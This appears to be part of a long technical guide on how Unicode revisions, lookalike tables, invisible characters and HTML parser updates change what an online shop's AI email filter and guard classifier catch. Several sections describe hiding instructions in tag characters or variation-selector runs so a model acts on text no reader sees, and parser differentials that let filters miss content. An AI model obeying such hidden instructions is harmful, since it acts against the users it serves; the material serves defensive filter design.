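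| Customer database | PostgreSQL 18, built-in Unicode 16.0, ICU with Unicode 18.0 | `unicode_version()` and `icu_unicode_version()` | **Two versions in one program** |
| HTML sanitizer | nh3 0.3.0, inner parser unknown | Package metadata | **Different parser from the employee's browser** |
| Link check and reply display | markdown-it-py 4.0.0 and markdown-it 14.1.0 | Package metadata | **Two Markdown parsers** |
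| Guard classifier's tokenizer | transformers 5.0.0, file hashes | `transformers.__version__` and the files | **Release omitted some normalization tables** |
| Main model and its tokenizer | Model name only | Provider's documentation | Unknown |

Mismatches are most urgent when one program checks text that another then acts on, as with the sanitizer and the browser, or the two Markdown parsers. markdown-it-py is a Python version of the JavaScript program markdown-it, but the projects number their releases separately, so the shop can't tell from the version numbers 4.0.0 and 14.1.0 whether the parsers agree. It has to run the same messages through both and compare the links. The sanitizer, nh3, is a compiled package that contains an HTML parser. If the package has an SBOM, the shop may find the parser's version there.

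The database's two Unicode versions have no effect on the filter if the shop uses the database only to store emails and retrieve them by order number. They would matter if the shop also used it to compare senders' names with a list of blocked customers.

The table also shows which upgrade the shop needs. For the masking rule to catch the rufiyaa sign, the shop needs a version of the `regex` package with Unicode 18.0 data. Updating Python wouldn't help, because the shop already has the latest release and the rule doesn't use Python's tables. Until the shop has the right version of `regex`, it can add the three new currency signs to the rule by hand.

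## Checking a Unicode revision for changes to normalization, character classes and lookalike tables

Once the shop knows that its money-masking rule needs Unicode 18.0 data, it has to find out what else the upgrade will change. A Unicode revision adds characters and corrects information about existing ones, such as where a line may break around them and which characters they resemble. The Unicode Consortium has promised never to alter some of this information, so an operator only needs to check the rest.

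### What Unicode promises never to change

The Unicode Consortium guarantees in the standard's core specification that a published character will keep its name, its code point and its decomposition, which determines how normalization rewrites it. The Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard* guarantees that once software has correctly normalized a string made entirely of characters in a given version, later versions will not change the result. Software that applies NFKC in ten years' time will still turn the "fi" ligature in the shop's invoice into f and i.

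Unicode's normalization stability policy doesn't cover code points that have no character yet. A normalizer leaves these unchanged, but newer tables may rewrite them once Unicode assigns them characters. For example, NFKC usually turns the small raised letters that phoneticians use into ordinary ones. When Unicode adds another raised letter, software with new tables may produce an ordinary letter while software with old tables keeps the raised one, and both comply with the policy. Spotify's username handling probably failed for a similar reason.

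People misunderstood the guarantee often enough that a Unicode Consortium background document proposed a "Stable Normalization Process", whose output would never change in any past or future version. An operator can get much of the same protection by checking for unassigned code points before normalizing. An unassigned code point may mean that the text is damaged or the tables are out of date, and either is worth logging.

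Case folding, which software uses to ignore capitalization when it compares text, is also fixed after publication. A character's place in the default set for identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables, is fixed too. Unicode 18.0 adds a similar guarantee for the mathematical symbols permitted in identifiers, so symbols can still be added to that set but no longer removed. Scherer and Hadley (2026) explain in *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations* that the committee had withheld this guarantee for the first few years so that it could fix egregious errors. A recently introduced property may therefore be less stable than an old one.

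### What can change for existing characters

The table below gives examples of both kinds of information. The 18.0 changes come from the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0* and *Unicode 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026), and the effects on filters are inferences.

| Information | Can it change? | Example | Possible effect on a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | No | NFKC always splits the "fi" ligature | None, if every program has the same tables |
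| Case folding | No | A always matches a | None, if every program has the same tables |
| Line breaking | Yes | 18.0 changed the en dash | Rarely any |
| Boundaries between visible characters | Yes | 18.0 changed a rule to improve Balinese | A length limit counts some text differently |
| Identifier_Status | Yes | 15.0 restricted a character that Persian spelling needs | A username check rejects names it used to accept |
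| Confusables | Yes | 18.0 removed some entries and added others | A lookalike check gives different results |

The last two rows come from UTS #39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026). Identifier_Status marks each character as Allowed or Restricted in names such as usernames and web addresses. The standard's editors maintain stability between versions where feasible, but write that it is "never guaranteed". An Allowed character can become Restricted as they learn more about how people use it. Sites that need to keep accepting existing names can override the new value.

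A new version can also break the script that imports the data. Unicode 9.0 split one file into two, and 13.0 changed the spelling of the property names, which Hadley and Pournader warned could make some parsers malfunction. In 17.0 the files moved to a different directory, so a script that still uses the old path will not find the 18.0 files. If the script then keeps its previous table, the filter will run on old data without a visible error.

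### How the skeleton algorithm finds lookalikes

Unicode's confusables file assigns characters a prototype, a character or short sequence that represents everything with that appearance. To compare two strings, software replaces the characters in each with their prototypes to produce a "skeleton", then checks whether the two skeletons match.

Suppose a customer writes "café" with a Cyrillic а in place of the Latin a. For text that runs from left to right, the algorithm has four steps:

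1. Convert the string to NFD. This splits é into a plain e and a combining acute accent, so the word now has five code points.
2. Remove default-ignorable characters, which software should display as nothing when it doesn't support them. This word has none.
3. Replace each character with its prototype. The Cyrillic а becomes a Latin a. The other characters are their own prototypes and stay as they are.
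4. Convert to NFD again, because a replacement can introduce new combining marks or leave them in the wrong order. Here nothing changes.

The skeleton is c, a, f, e and an accent. The ordinary spelling of "café" has the same skeleton, so the two words are confusable. Without the first step, the comparison could fail to match even the NFC and NFD forms of the ordinary spelling. If the text contains right-to-left letters, the software first arranges the characters in the order a reader would see them.

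A skeleton is useful only for comparing text. The table maps m to the pair "rn", so "modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern". If the shop replaced its emails with their skeletons, an order for a modem would become an order for a "rnodern". Hadley and Pournader warn against using the mappings as a normalization. The shop can safely compare the skeleton of each word in an email with the skeleton of "confidential" and leave the email unchanged.

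Even then, short keywords will cause false alarms in other languages. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has the same skeleton as the English "cop". Hadley and Pournader warn that a test for words with lookalikes in another script will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. They designed the data mainly for identifiers, where a false alarm means that a user has one name rejected. An AI filter that applies the data to whole emails checks many more words, so it has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

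### Why lookalike tables and NFKC disagree

NFKC and the confusables table both replace unusual characters with more familiar ones, but NFKC matches them by meaning and the table by appearance. The long s (ſ), a form of s common in eighteenth-century printing, resembles an f. NFKC turns it into s, while the table maps it to f. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, the developer of the username-checking library namespace-guard, reports 30 more conflicts of this kind. They involve decorative versions of capital I, zero and one, which the table maps to the letters l and o.

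Because of these conflicts, the order of steps matters. Suppose a bookseller's assistant receives the word "Congreſs", copied from an old title page. If it applies NFKC first, the word becomes "Congress" and the lookalike table changes nothing. If it applies the lookalike table first, the word becomes "Congrefs", which NFKC leaves unchanged, and a rule that looks for "congress" doesn't match. A developer who swaps the two steps while tidying the code will change what the filter catches, even though every library and data file stays the same.

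At first paultendo described the 31 entries as wrong, but he withdrew this after surveying other software. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, he argues that the entries are right for comparing appearances and that none of them would let an impostor through. This argument is reasonable for a username check, which can reject a name containing a long s whichever letter it maps to, but it doesn't help a filter that rewrites an email and then searches it for keywords.

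His library offers a shorter table for programs that apply NFKC first. With Unicode 16.0 data, his script found 1,402 single characters that the confusables file maps to a Latin letter or digit. It left 797 of them (57%) out of the shorter table because NFKC already changes them. If an upgrade removes the NFKC step, as version 5 of transformers did with some tokenizers' normalization tables, a filter that uses the shorter table will miss those 797 characters.

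The script also uses the normalization tables of the machine it runs on, so two developers could give it the same confusables file and get different results.

### The entries that Unicode 18.0 removed

Unicode 18.0 removed many lines from the confusables file. The change began when Ken Lunde, who chairs the committee's group on Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, noticed that the file listed many compatibility ideographs by mistake. These are duplicate Chinese characters that Unicode includes mainly for compatibility with older standards. Roozbeh Pournader, an editor of UTS #39, then wrote a script to find every entry for a character that never appears in NFD text.

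The official algorithm could never reach these entries because it first converts the string to NFD, which replaces the characters in question before the table lookup. Pournader wrote in Scherer and Hadley's report that the removals would have "absolutely no effect" on the algorithm's results, which is correct for software that follows the algorithm.

Not all software converts text to NFD before checking for lookalikes. In paultendo's survey, ICU and Chrome's check for deceptive web addresses do, while the Rust compiler converts text to NFC before running the standard algorithm. The Python library confusable_homoglyphs doesn't normalize text before looking up each character in a table derived from Unicode's file. django-registration, a package that handles website sign-ups, uses that library to check usernames and email addresses. dnstwist, a tool that finds lookalike domain names, also works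 on raw characters, but its list is curated, so a change to Unicode's file won't necessarily affect it. The survey puts Firefox in the same group as dnstwist, although it describes Firefox as only restricting which scripts can appear together.

If the maintainers of a library like confusable_homoglyphs regenerate its table from the 18.0 file, the library will probably stop recognizing the characters whose entries were removed. It would raise no error, and the change would look like a routine data update. This is an inference from how the library works and what the committee removed, and neither Scherer and Hadley nor paultendo reports testing it. Most of the removed entries concern Chinese characters, so a check for imitations of English words would lose little coverage, while one that protects Chinese or Japanese names could lose a lot.

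The fix is to convert the text to NFD and then look up each character in the result, which restores every match that the official algorithm makes. Two of the removed pairs will still not match, but the official algorithm never treated them as confusable. The program must also pass on the normalized text. Many of the removed characters become ordinary ones under NFD, so the check will correctly find nothing suspicious in the converted text. If the program then stores or forwards the original, it has approved one string and used another, as ipaddress could in Python 3.8.

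Keeping the old table would also avoid the loss, but the filter would miss the new entries in 18.0. The committee took some of these from suggestions that David Corbett submitted in 2018 and 2019. Because suggestions can wait years, a character missing from the table may still resemble another.

Some of the additions could cause false alarms. Fourteen of them list a punctuation mark or similar sign as confusable with the vertical bar. One of these marks is the danda, which ends sentences in Hindi. The request came from Unicode's locale data project, where the vertical bar is part of the file syntax and contributors sometimes typed a danda by mistake. A filter that flags every character resembling an English keyboard symbol could now flag almost any email in Hindi.

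Additions also change the skeletons of text that a company has already stored. The January report lists new entries for ten vowel signs in Thaana, the script of the Maldives. Suppose the shop stores the names of blocked senders as skeletons computed with Unicode 17.0. After the upgrade, a blocked Maldivian sender's name may produce a skeleton that doesn't match the stored one, and the email will pass. Hadley and Pournader require software to migrate such data whenever it adopts a new version. The shop should also keep the original names, because it can't recover them from the skeletons.

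### Why beta data is unsafe to ship

The Unicode Consortium publishes draft data months before each release so that developers can test their software. In February 2026 it described the details of the new currency symbols as unlikely to change (Unicode Consortium, 2026). In May, Constable (2026), the chair of the Unicode Technical Committee, announced the beta and wrote that the set of characters was "considered stable". According to the beta notes, there were 13,047 new characters, and their code points and names could no longer change.

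The Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) record that in July the committee postponed Chisoi, an alphabetic script with 40 characters, to Unicode 19.0 and renamed all 11,328 characters of the ancient Chinese Seal script. Postponing Chisoi reduced the number of new characters to 13,007.

The committee was following decisions by the international working group that maintains ISO/IEC 10646, a parallel standard that has to match Unicode. That group meets only once a year. Ken Whistler, a longtime committee member, called such late removals highly disruptive because many data files were already prepared. Markus Scherer had to redo several sets of them, including the security data for UTS #39.

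None of this broke the stability policy, since its guarantees begin when a version is published. But if a company had shipped the beta data, its software would now treat 40 unassigned code points as letters and digits. Its patterns for "any digit" would match code points that the final 18.0 tables omit, creating version skew with software that uses those tables.

The data might also be wrong, because Chisoi's code points are now only provisional. At the same meeting, the committee moved a provisionally assigned letter from another script by one place to make room for two new signs. If Chisoi's characters are moved in the same way, the beta tables will describe the wrong characters.

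The beta is still worth using for tests. The Consortium encourages developers to add it to internal versions of their software but tells them not to release products based on it. Before release, the operator should regenerate every table from the final files, including any that a script derived from the beta, such as a shortened lookalike table or stored skeletons.

### How character classes change the meaning of a rule

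When a filter rule uses a character class, such as "any letter" or "any currency symbol", upgrading the regular-expression engine's Unicode tables can change what the rule matches even if nobody edits the rule. The technical standard *Unicode Regular Expressions* (UTS #18; Davis, 2025) gives the example of a currency-symbol pattern whose results differ between Unicode 2.0 and 2.1 because 2.1 added the euro sign.

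A larger character class can make a filter stricter or more permissive, depending on how the rule uses it. The shop's masking rule covers more symbols when the currency symbol class grows. A rule that accepts only letters, digits and punctuation accepts more characters when those classes grow. A rule that rejects unassigned code points will accept all the new characters after the upgrade to 18.0, and the guard classifier behind it has probably seen few of them in training.

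Listing the characters by hand avoids these changes, but the list soon goes out of date. Davis considers long lists impractical and prone to error. He also warns that the examples in the standard come from particular versions of Unicode and that he doesn't update them with each release, so a developer who copies the characters from one into a filter may start with a list that is already years old.

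Rules that refer to characters by name can also fail. Some engines used the name "BELL" for an old control character that made terminals beep, and they broke when Unicode gave that name to a picture of a bell. A pattern may also match nothing, without an error, if it names a character that doesn't exist. A rule that used the beta names of the Seal characters could fail this way under the final version of 18.0. The `\N{...}` notation that Davis describes is a better choice for a filter because it should produce a syntax error if the name is undefined.

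For about a year, readers had trouble finding the current edition of this standard. Version 25 is dated 16 January 2025, and its approved changes include a clarification of how changes in property values affect regular expressions. Because of what Scherer and Hadley call a clerical error or oversight, no other page linked to it, and the link for the latest version still led to the February 2022 edition. Michel Mariani reported the outdated page in November 2025, and the group completed the publication in January 2026. Mariani suggested that the old page might explain why several JavaScript engines lacked four newer properties, but the report doesn't confirm this. The mistake affected only the document, so engines that took their data from Unicode's files would have classified characters correctly throughout.

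Operators can find out how a class has grown without waiting for the documentation. Unicode's Age property records the version that introduced each character. An engine that supports this property can select the characters in 18.0, subtract those already in 17.0 and keep only those in a given class. For the shop's currency rule, the result should be the rufiyaa, dirham and rial signs.

To find older characters that have moved from one class to another, which the Age property doesn't show, the operator can run each class in the filter against every code point with both the old and new engines and compare the results. A computer can do this quickly. The operator can then review the differences and decide whether each rule should apply to the characters that have joined or left its classes.

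## Checking how a Unicode revision treats invisible characters

Unicode's algorithm for comparing lookalikes first removes default-ignorable characters, which are normally invisible. A filter that removed them from whole emails would misspell Persian words and turn the Scottish flag emoji into a plain black flag. A filter that kept them all could pass the model text that no employee can see. Unicode has also changed its rules about where these characters belong, most recently in version 18.0, so a filter may be following outdated rules.

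### Who needs invisible characters

Persian uses the Arabic script, in which most letters join to the next one. Some words need a break in the joining but no space, such as "mikhāham" ("I want"), where the prefix "mi" stands apart from the verb. Writers produce this break with a zero-width non-joiner, which Iran's national character standard calls a "pseudo space", according to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*. The zero-width joiner marks characters that should connect more closely. In Indian scripts, the two characters select the form that a consonant takes before another consonant. Sinhala needs a joiner to write the first syllable of "Sri Lanka", and joiners also combine several pictures into one emoji, such as a family.

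Thai, Khmer and Burmese don't put visible spaces between words, so writers can mark the boundaries with a zero-width space. The soft hyphen, common on web pages, marks where a long word may break at the end of a line and is invisible unless the word breaks there.

A variation selector is a character that specifies which form of the preceding character to display. One selector turns a plain black heart into the red emoji. Others specify a particular form of a Chinese character, which matters to people whose names use an unusual form. Unicode has 260 variation selectors, including four for Mongolian.

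Tag characters are invisible counterparts of the letters, digits and symbols on an English keyboard. Some flag emoji contain them. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services, explains that the flag of England is a black flag followed by five tag letters for the region code and a final tag that ends the sequence. Software that supports the flag displays these seven code points as one picture.

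### Why a model receives text that a reader can't see

Unicode made these characters ignorable so that old software could display new text. Under the traditional rule, given in the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences*, if a variation selector is invalid or unsupported, software shows the character before it as usual and keeps the selector invisible. Without this rule, an old phone might show an empty box after every red heart emoji.

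The rule applies to drawing text on a screen, but a tokenizer usually converts invisible characters into tokens like any others. An employee may therefore see a two-line email while the model also receives a hidden paragraph. AWS reports that language models can read and act on text written in tag characters. It describes an email assistant that, when a user asks for a summary, also follows an instruction the user can't see.

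Invisible characters also cause trouble by accident. Suppose the online shop's customer copies the word "confidential" from a web page that put a soft hyphen in the middle. The word looks normal, but the shop's keyword rule doesn't match it. Normalization doesn't help, because even NFKC leaves soft hyphens in.

A filter can also miss invisible characters by checking the wrong category. Unicode classes joiners, tags and soft hyphens as "format" characters, but it classes variation selectors as combining marks, along with accents. A rule that removes format characters therefore leaves variation selectors in the text, as does a rule that accepts letters and marks from every language. The default-ignorable property is a better basis for a rule because it includes both groups, as well as some unassigned code points that Unicode has reserved for future invisible characters.

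### What happened when tags and joiners changed status

Unicode introduced tag characters to invisibly label the language of plain text. It later deprecated them, meaning that it strongly discouraged their use. By version 9.0, published in 2016, it had narrowed this advice. That edition of the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* deprecates only the use of tags for labeling languages, leaving them available for flags.

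A filter written under the older advice could reasonably delete every tag character, but today that would break the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. A filter that deletes whatever Unicode's data files mark as deprecated could fail more seriously. After the tag letters lost that mark, updating the filter's data would have made it let them through, including any that spelled out a hidden message. This is an inference from how such a filter would work, not a reported incident.

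A deprecated character remains valid. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance* explains that deprecation doesn't remove a character from the standard or from existing text. An operator therefore can't expect other software to reject deprecated characters.

Unicode 15.0, released in 2022, restricted the zero-width joiner and non-joiner in usernames and other identifiers. A check with older data may accept two names that look identical and differ only by one of these characters. A check with newer data rejects the name that contains the character, but it also rejects Persian names that need a non-joiner. Hadley and Pournader describe the limited contexts in which an identifier may contain a joiner or non-joiner, so a site can allow them there without accepting them everywhere.

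This change is riskier for an AI filter if its developer used the identifier data to clean free text. After the upgrade to 15.0, the filter would start removing non-joiners from Persian emails, even though nobody had edited its rules.

Unicode's general rules for identifiers, which programming languages follow, treat joiners more leniently. On a C++ mailing list in January 2024, a developer was surprised that a programming language had to opt out of allowing joiners rather than opt in. Leroy (2024), from the Unicode Consortium, replied that modern languages such as Persian need them. He added that excluding joiners would do little for security, because identifiers have always been able to contain variation selectors, which have a visible effect even more rarely. An identifier can therefore contain characters that readers cannot see.

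### How C2PA's hidden records reached the Unicode committee

C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a piece of content, for instance to show that an AI system produced it. Unlike an image or PDF file, plain text has no room for such a record, so C2PA's specification includes a way to encode the record in the text itself using variation selectors. C2PA gives each of the 256 possible byte values its own selector, which uses all the selectors except the four for Mongolian.

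In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the Unicode Technical Committee on 13 January about C2PA's scheme for embedding metadata in text. They quote C2PA's explanation that it chose variation selectors because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" but are still valid Unicode characters. The text looks the same to a reader and still works as plain text, and the metadata stays with it when someone copies and pastes it.

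Constable and Hadley suspected that European law had made the matter urgent. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, due to apply from August 2026, requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. Constable and Hadley wrote that regulators might expect a mark even in a plain .txt file, although people who work on Unicode might assume the rule means formats such as PDF and HTML. The two expected Microsoft, for one, to argue that plain text should be exempt.

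The committee had recently considered another proposal, to add two control characters that would mark text as AI-generated. It broadly agreed with a working group that such information belongs in markup. The group had pointed out that invisible control characters can interfere with searching and with how letters combine on screen, and that Unicode had already abandoned several similar schemes, including language tags.

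Constable and Hadley conceded that this objection would probably not persuade C2PA, whose design places the record where it is unlikely to disrupt either process. Their stronger argument was that C2PA writes long runs of selectors, which breaks Unicode's rule that a variation sequence is one character followed by one selector. But the chapter containing this rule didn't mention conformance, so readers had to find a definition elsewhere in the standard to learn that the rule was binding. Constable and Hadley asked whether the wording was clear enough and whether Unicode should talk to C2PA and the EU's AI Office, but they made no recommendation.

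*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 16 March 2026) proposed an answer to the first question. It formally defined variation sequences and introduced the idea of a "misplaced" default-ignorable character, one in a position where software can't reasonably interpret it. Examples are a second variation selector right after the first, a selector after a line break, and a tag character outside a valid flag. The same invisible character twice in a row is nearly always misplaced too, although the code inside a flag can legitimately repeat a letter.

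The proposal reversed the traditional display rule for misplaced characters. Freytag and colleagues wrote that software should show the symbol for a missing character, usually an empty box, rather than interpret or ignore the misplaced one. They gave security as the reason, since misplaced characters can hide information from users and aid "cross-prompt injection attacks", in which content that an AI system processes contains someone else's instructions.

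The beta of Unicode 18.0 followed in May with revised text on variation sequences, which Constable said had not been completely clear in earlier versions. When the final version came out in September, the Unicode Consortium announced that the revision clarified which uses of variation selectors conform to the standard. The Consortium also recommended making nonconforming uses visible, and cited research showing that runs of invisible selectors can be used to attack AI applications.

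For an AI filter, Unicode's position is easier to work with than C2PA's. A filter can distinguish one selector after a heart from a run of several hundred without decoding the run. To distinguish a genuine C2PA record from a hidden message, it would have to decode the run and check its signature. Any program that strips selectors also deletes C2PA's record. But C2PA was trying to solve a real problem, and Unicode's new wording doesn't give companies another way to label a .txt file.

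### What version 18.0 changes for a filter

Installing the Unicode 18.0 tables won't make an existing filter catch runs of variation selectors. The new version changes the rules for using these characters, but normalization still leaves them unchanged. If a developer relied on the old display rule and treated stray selectors as harmless, the filter will keep letting them through until someone edits it.

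The operator also can't count on employees seeing the misuse, because one employee's browser may show a row of boxes where another's shows nothing. The announcement describes the display advice as a recommendation, and the Unicode Consortium says the standard's implementation guidelines, including its section on security, are best practice and not binding.

Software that followed the March proposal would still leave some selectors invisible. A single selector after a suitable character may have no defined effect today, but a later version of Unicode could define one. Freytag and colleagues therefore wanted software to treat the pair as unsupported and keep hiding the selector. They proposed showing the box only for selectors that can't belong to any valid pair.

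Some filters use a list of the character and selector pairs Unicode has defined, and remove every other selector. The list needs updating with each version. The Unicode Consortium's beta notes for 18.0 describe 27 new pairs, 17 for the strokes that make up Chinese characters and the rest for mathematical symbols and a script letter z. A filter with the 17.0 list would remove the selectors in the new pairs. The damage would be slight, because the underlying character stays and only its appearance changes.

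A filter that rejects every run of selectors may instead block honest text. If a customer drafts a complaint with a writing tool that adds a C2PA record labeling it as AI-generated, the shop's filter may reject the email because of that record. A 1,000-byte record also adds 1,000 invisible characters, which take up almost 4,000 bytes in UTF-8 and raise the token count, so the email could exceed a length limit.

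The definition of a misplaced character may also change. Freytag and colleagues suggested telling readers that later versions of the standard might refine the criteria. One criterion covers invisible code points that Unicode hasn't assigned, so its results already depend on the version of the tables. An operator who builds a filter on these criteria should add the version of the criteria to the inventory.

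### AWS's advice on removing tag characters

AWS recommends removing tag characters before text reaches the model, but warns that a Java function commonly suggested online for this can fail. Java stores each tag character as a pair of units called surrogates, and a malformed string can contain unpaired ones. If the function deletes a tag character that sits between two unpaired surrogates, they become adjacent and can form a new tag character. The function has already passed that point in the string, so the new tag character stays in the output.

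AWS's version repeats the cleaning until the text stops changing, and it also deletes unpaired surrogate halves. Spotify's test for usernames relied on the same principle, that cleaning the text again should not change it. AWS considers one pass enough in Python, which doesn't combine the halves.

The Java sample also deletes some ordinary text. It looks for unpaired halves by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, and some complete characters have last 16 bits in the same range. These include 2,048 rare Chinese characters and, since Unicode 18.0, another 2,048 from the ancient Seal script. Few customers will write in Seal script, but its addition shows that a new version of Unicode can increase the amount of text an unchanged cleaner damages. A developer who adapts the sample should test the whole code point.

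Operators can also block such text with Guardrails, a filtering service for AI applications on AWS. AWS suggests two "denied topics", descriptions of content that the service should refuse. These topics can block or detect a message but can't pass on a cleaned copy. AWS advises testing them for false alarms on normal traffic. That test should include Chinese and Japanese names as well as flags, because the sample phrases for one topic actually encode variation selectors of the kind that Chinese characters use.

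Both cleaning functions target tag characters and unpaired surrogates, so they leave variation selectors in the text. An operator who relied on them alone to handle invisible characters would still be exposed to the problem Unicode described in September. AWS also presents the functions as one defense among several, because the effect of hidden characters depends heavily on the model that processes them.

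### Removing, rejecting or showing them

Removing every invisible character is simple and leaves nothing hidden, but it changes what people wrote. Persian letters join where they shouldn't, combined letters in Sinhala split, and a family emoji turns into separate people. A language model can probably still understand the email, but the damage is worse if the shop stores a customer's name with the resulting misspelling or quotes the altered text in a reply. According to the Unicode Consortium, deleting characters that a program can't interpret changes the meaning of the text, so the shop should keep the original and log what it removed.

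Rejecting the message avoids silent changes. It works well for an order number or a discount code, where no language needs an invisible character and the customer can type the code again. It works badly for email, because the shop would reject messages with a red heart emoji, which usually includes an invisible character.

Showing the characters as boxes on the screen helps employees but doesn't change what the model receives. To protect the model, the filter has to put a visible marker into the text. Unicode has a replacement character for this kind of purpose, usually drawn as a question mark in a diamond. A marker also keeps the text on either side apart, which avoids the problem that AWS found in Java. The Consortium similarly warns that removing noncharacters, code points it will never assign, from outside text can cause security problems, and it says software may substitute the replacement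 character instead.

The best treatment for free text depends on the character and its position. The table shows rules the shop could use for emails, based largely on the March proposal.

| Character | Keep it when | Otherwise | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiner or non-joiner | It stands between letters of a script that uses it, or inside an emoji | Replace it with a marker | Spoils text that uses a joiner to show the connected form of a single letter |
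| Variation selector | It is the only one after a character that can take it | Replace the whole run with one marker | Deletes C2PA records |
| Tag character | It belongs to a valid flag | Replace the whole run with one marker | The list of valid flags needs updating |
| Zero-width space | The text around it is Thai, Khmer, Burmese or Japanese | Delete it | Long words may wrap differently |
| Soft hyphen | Never | Delete it | Long words may wrap differently |

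These rules keep ordinary Persian intact and still expose long runs of hidden characters. They take more work than deleting every invisible character, because the filter has to recognize scripts and emoji using Unicode data that will change. A shop that receives messages only in English might decide it's good enough to delete all invisible characters except the selectors and joiners in emoji.

The shop should apply its chosen treatment once and send the result to every later step, including the model. Its keyword rule can then ignore any remaining joiners when comparing words, because the text sent to the model no longer contains the hidden runs that the rule would not detect.

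## Checking changes to HTML parsing

Before the shop's filter can look for keywords or invisible characters in the courier's tracking page, a parser has to identify the page's text. Web pages often contain markup errors, which browsers repair instead of refusing the page. A sanitizer or text extractor that repairs them differently will check different text from what the customer or the model reads.

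### How a browser repairs a page

An HTML parser works in two stages. Tokenization splits the characters into tags, text and comments. Tree construction then decides which element contains which, and makes many of the repairs to invalid markup. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (Klein and Johns, 2024) gives tables as an example. Only certain elements may be directly inside a table, so browsers move anything else to just before it. The standard's name for this is foster parenting. Browsers can't reject pages with invalid markup, because it is so common that many sites would stop working.

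Suppose someone at the courier has typed a word in the wrong place:

`<table><tr><td>Monday delivery</td></tr>Cancelled: </table>Tuesday delivery`

Python's standard library has a simple parser for such text. The *html.parser* documentation shows that the parser reports each piece of text as it encounters it and doesn't check that end tags match start tags. An extractor built on it returns "Monday delivery Cancelled: Tuesday delivery". A browser splits the fragment into the same tokens, but "Cancelled:" isn't in a table cell, so the browser moves it in front of the table and the customer reads "Cancelled: Monday delivery Tuesday delivery".

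An assistant working from the extracted text would probably say that Tuesday's delivery is cancelled, while the page on the customer's screen seems to say that Monday's is. A rule that matches the word "cancelled" works either way, but one that matches a phrase may not, and a guard classifier would classify a sentence that isn't on the page. Upgrading the extractor might not help. Klein and Johns point out that a parser can never fully follow the standard if it reports its results piece by piece, because a later tag may require it to move something it has already reported.

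### A standard without version numbers

The HTML Standard changes continuously and has no numbered versions, so an operator can't pin a version of it as they might pin Unicode 18.0. They could save a dated copy, but browsers wouldn't keep to it.

In 2025, the HTML standard changed how browsers write angle brackets in attributes, which are extra information inside a tag, such as the description of a picture. When a browser converted its tree back into text, which programmers call serialization, it used to leave these brackets unchanged. It now writes them as the codes `&lt;` and `&gt;`. Google tried this out before the standard required it, and the trial ended on 10% of Chrome's stable version, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025). The editors changed the standard on 20 May. On the same day, WebKit, the engine behind Safari, adopted the change, which van Kesteren had requested in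 *Escape &lt; and &gt; when serializing HTML attribute values* (2025). Bentkowski's *HTML spec change* (2025) gave 24 June as the date when all users of Chrome 138 and Firefox 140 would have it.

During the trial, two employees with the same version of Chrome could have gotten different text from the same page, and an inventory of version numbers would not have shown why.

The new rule makes sanitizers harder to fool. It changes only the text a program gets when it requests a page's HTML from the browser. Browsers still parse pages as before, and a program that reads an attribute's value directly gets the same result. Suppose the shop's agent requests the page's HTML, and a filter masks part codes written in angle brackets, such as `<M-40>`, including those in picture descriptions. After the update, the browser writes `&lt;M-40&gt;` in the description, and the filter no longer matches it.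 Bentkowski warns of a similar problem in ordinary websites that use a regular expression to extract an attribute from the page's HTML. He also expects tests that compare a page with a saved copy to fail, which would alert the operator.

Browser parsing is still changing in smaller ways. Klein and Johns list `select`, the element that makes drop-down menus, among those that may contain only specific elements. WebKit's *News from WWDC26* announces that developers can design these menus freely in the Safari 27 beta. Such menus need richer content than the older rules allow, so a sanitizer that follows those rules will probably drop markup that a newer browser keeps. If the courier puts delivery times in such a menu, the assistant and the customer might see different labels.

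In November 2026, a preview version of Safari also began to end an open paragraph when it reaches a `search` element, according to notes on a WebKit news page. This would affect only a rule that checks whether two words appear in the same paragraph. Browsers usually install such changes automatically, including on the computers of employees who read the assistant's replies.

### Python updates that changed extracted text

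In 2025, Python's developers changed html.parser to follow the HTML Standard more closely. The changes first appeared in August in version 3.13.6, which was announced as a maintenance release with around 200 bug fixes and other improvements (Python, 2025). In October, the developers included them in security releases for versions 3.9 through 3.12 (Python, 2025). For about two months, fully updated copies of Python 3.13 and 3.12 could therefore extract different text from the same page.

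Some of the changes make an extractor return more text, and others make it return less. If a comment's closing mark contains a stray exclamation point, html.parser now ends the comment there, so the extractor returns the text after it, which it used to skip. If the mark contains a stray space instead, the comment no longer ends there, so the extractor skips text it used to return. Both changes match the standard. They improve a filter when a browser reads the page next, but they create a new parser differential if the next program runs on an older version of Python.

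A change in how Python's HTML parser treats unfinished tags affected the web framework Django. Django's `strip_tags()` function removes tags and keeps the text between them. In *strip_tags() and test_parsing_errors() fails with patched Python versions*, MeggyCal reported that the function returned different text after the Linux distribution openSUSE applied the Python fix, even though Django's code had not changed. When the input ended partway through a tag, the old parser kept the unfinished tag as text and the new one discarded it.

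Suppose a customer's email to a shop ends with `<p>Invoice 17 <confidential` because the sender forgot a closing bracket. With the old parser, `strip_tags()` returns "Invoice 17 <confidential", and the shop's filter holds the email for review because it matches the keyword "confidential". With the new parser, the function returns "Invoice 17", and the filter finds no match. If the model receives the same extracted text, the word is missing from its input too, but if it receives the original email, its input includes a word that the filter didn't check. The change in the function's output is documented, but its effect on an AI filter is an inference.

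An operator who followed Django's release notes would have had no warning of the change. Django's developers accepted Python's new behavior, adjusted their tests, and concluded that a change affecting only tests needed no release note. Django's security team had prompted Python's fix after private reports, because certain inputs could make the old parser extremely slow.

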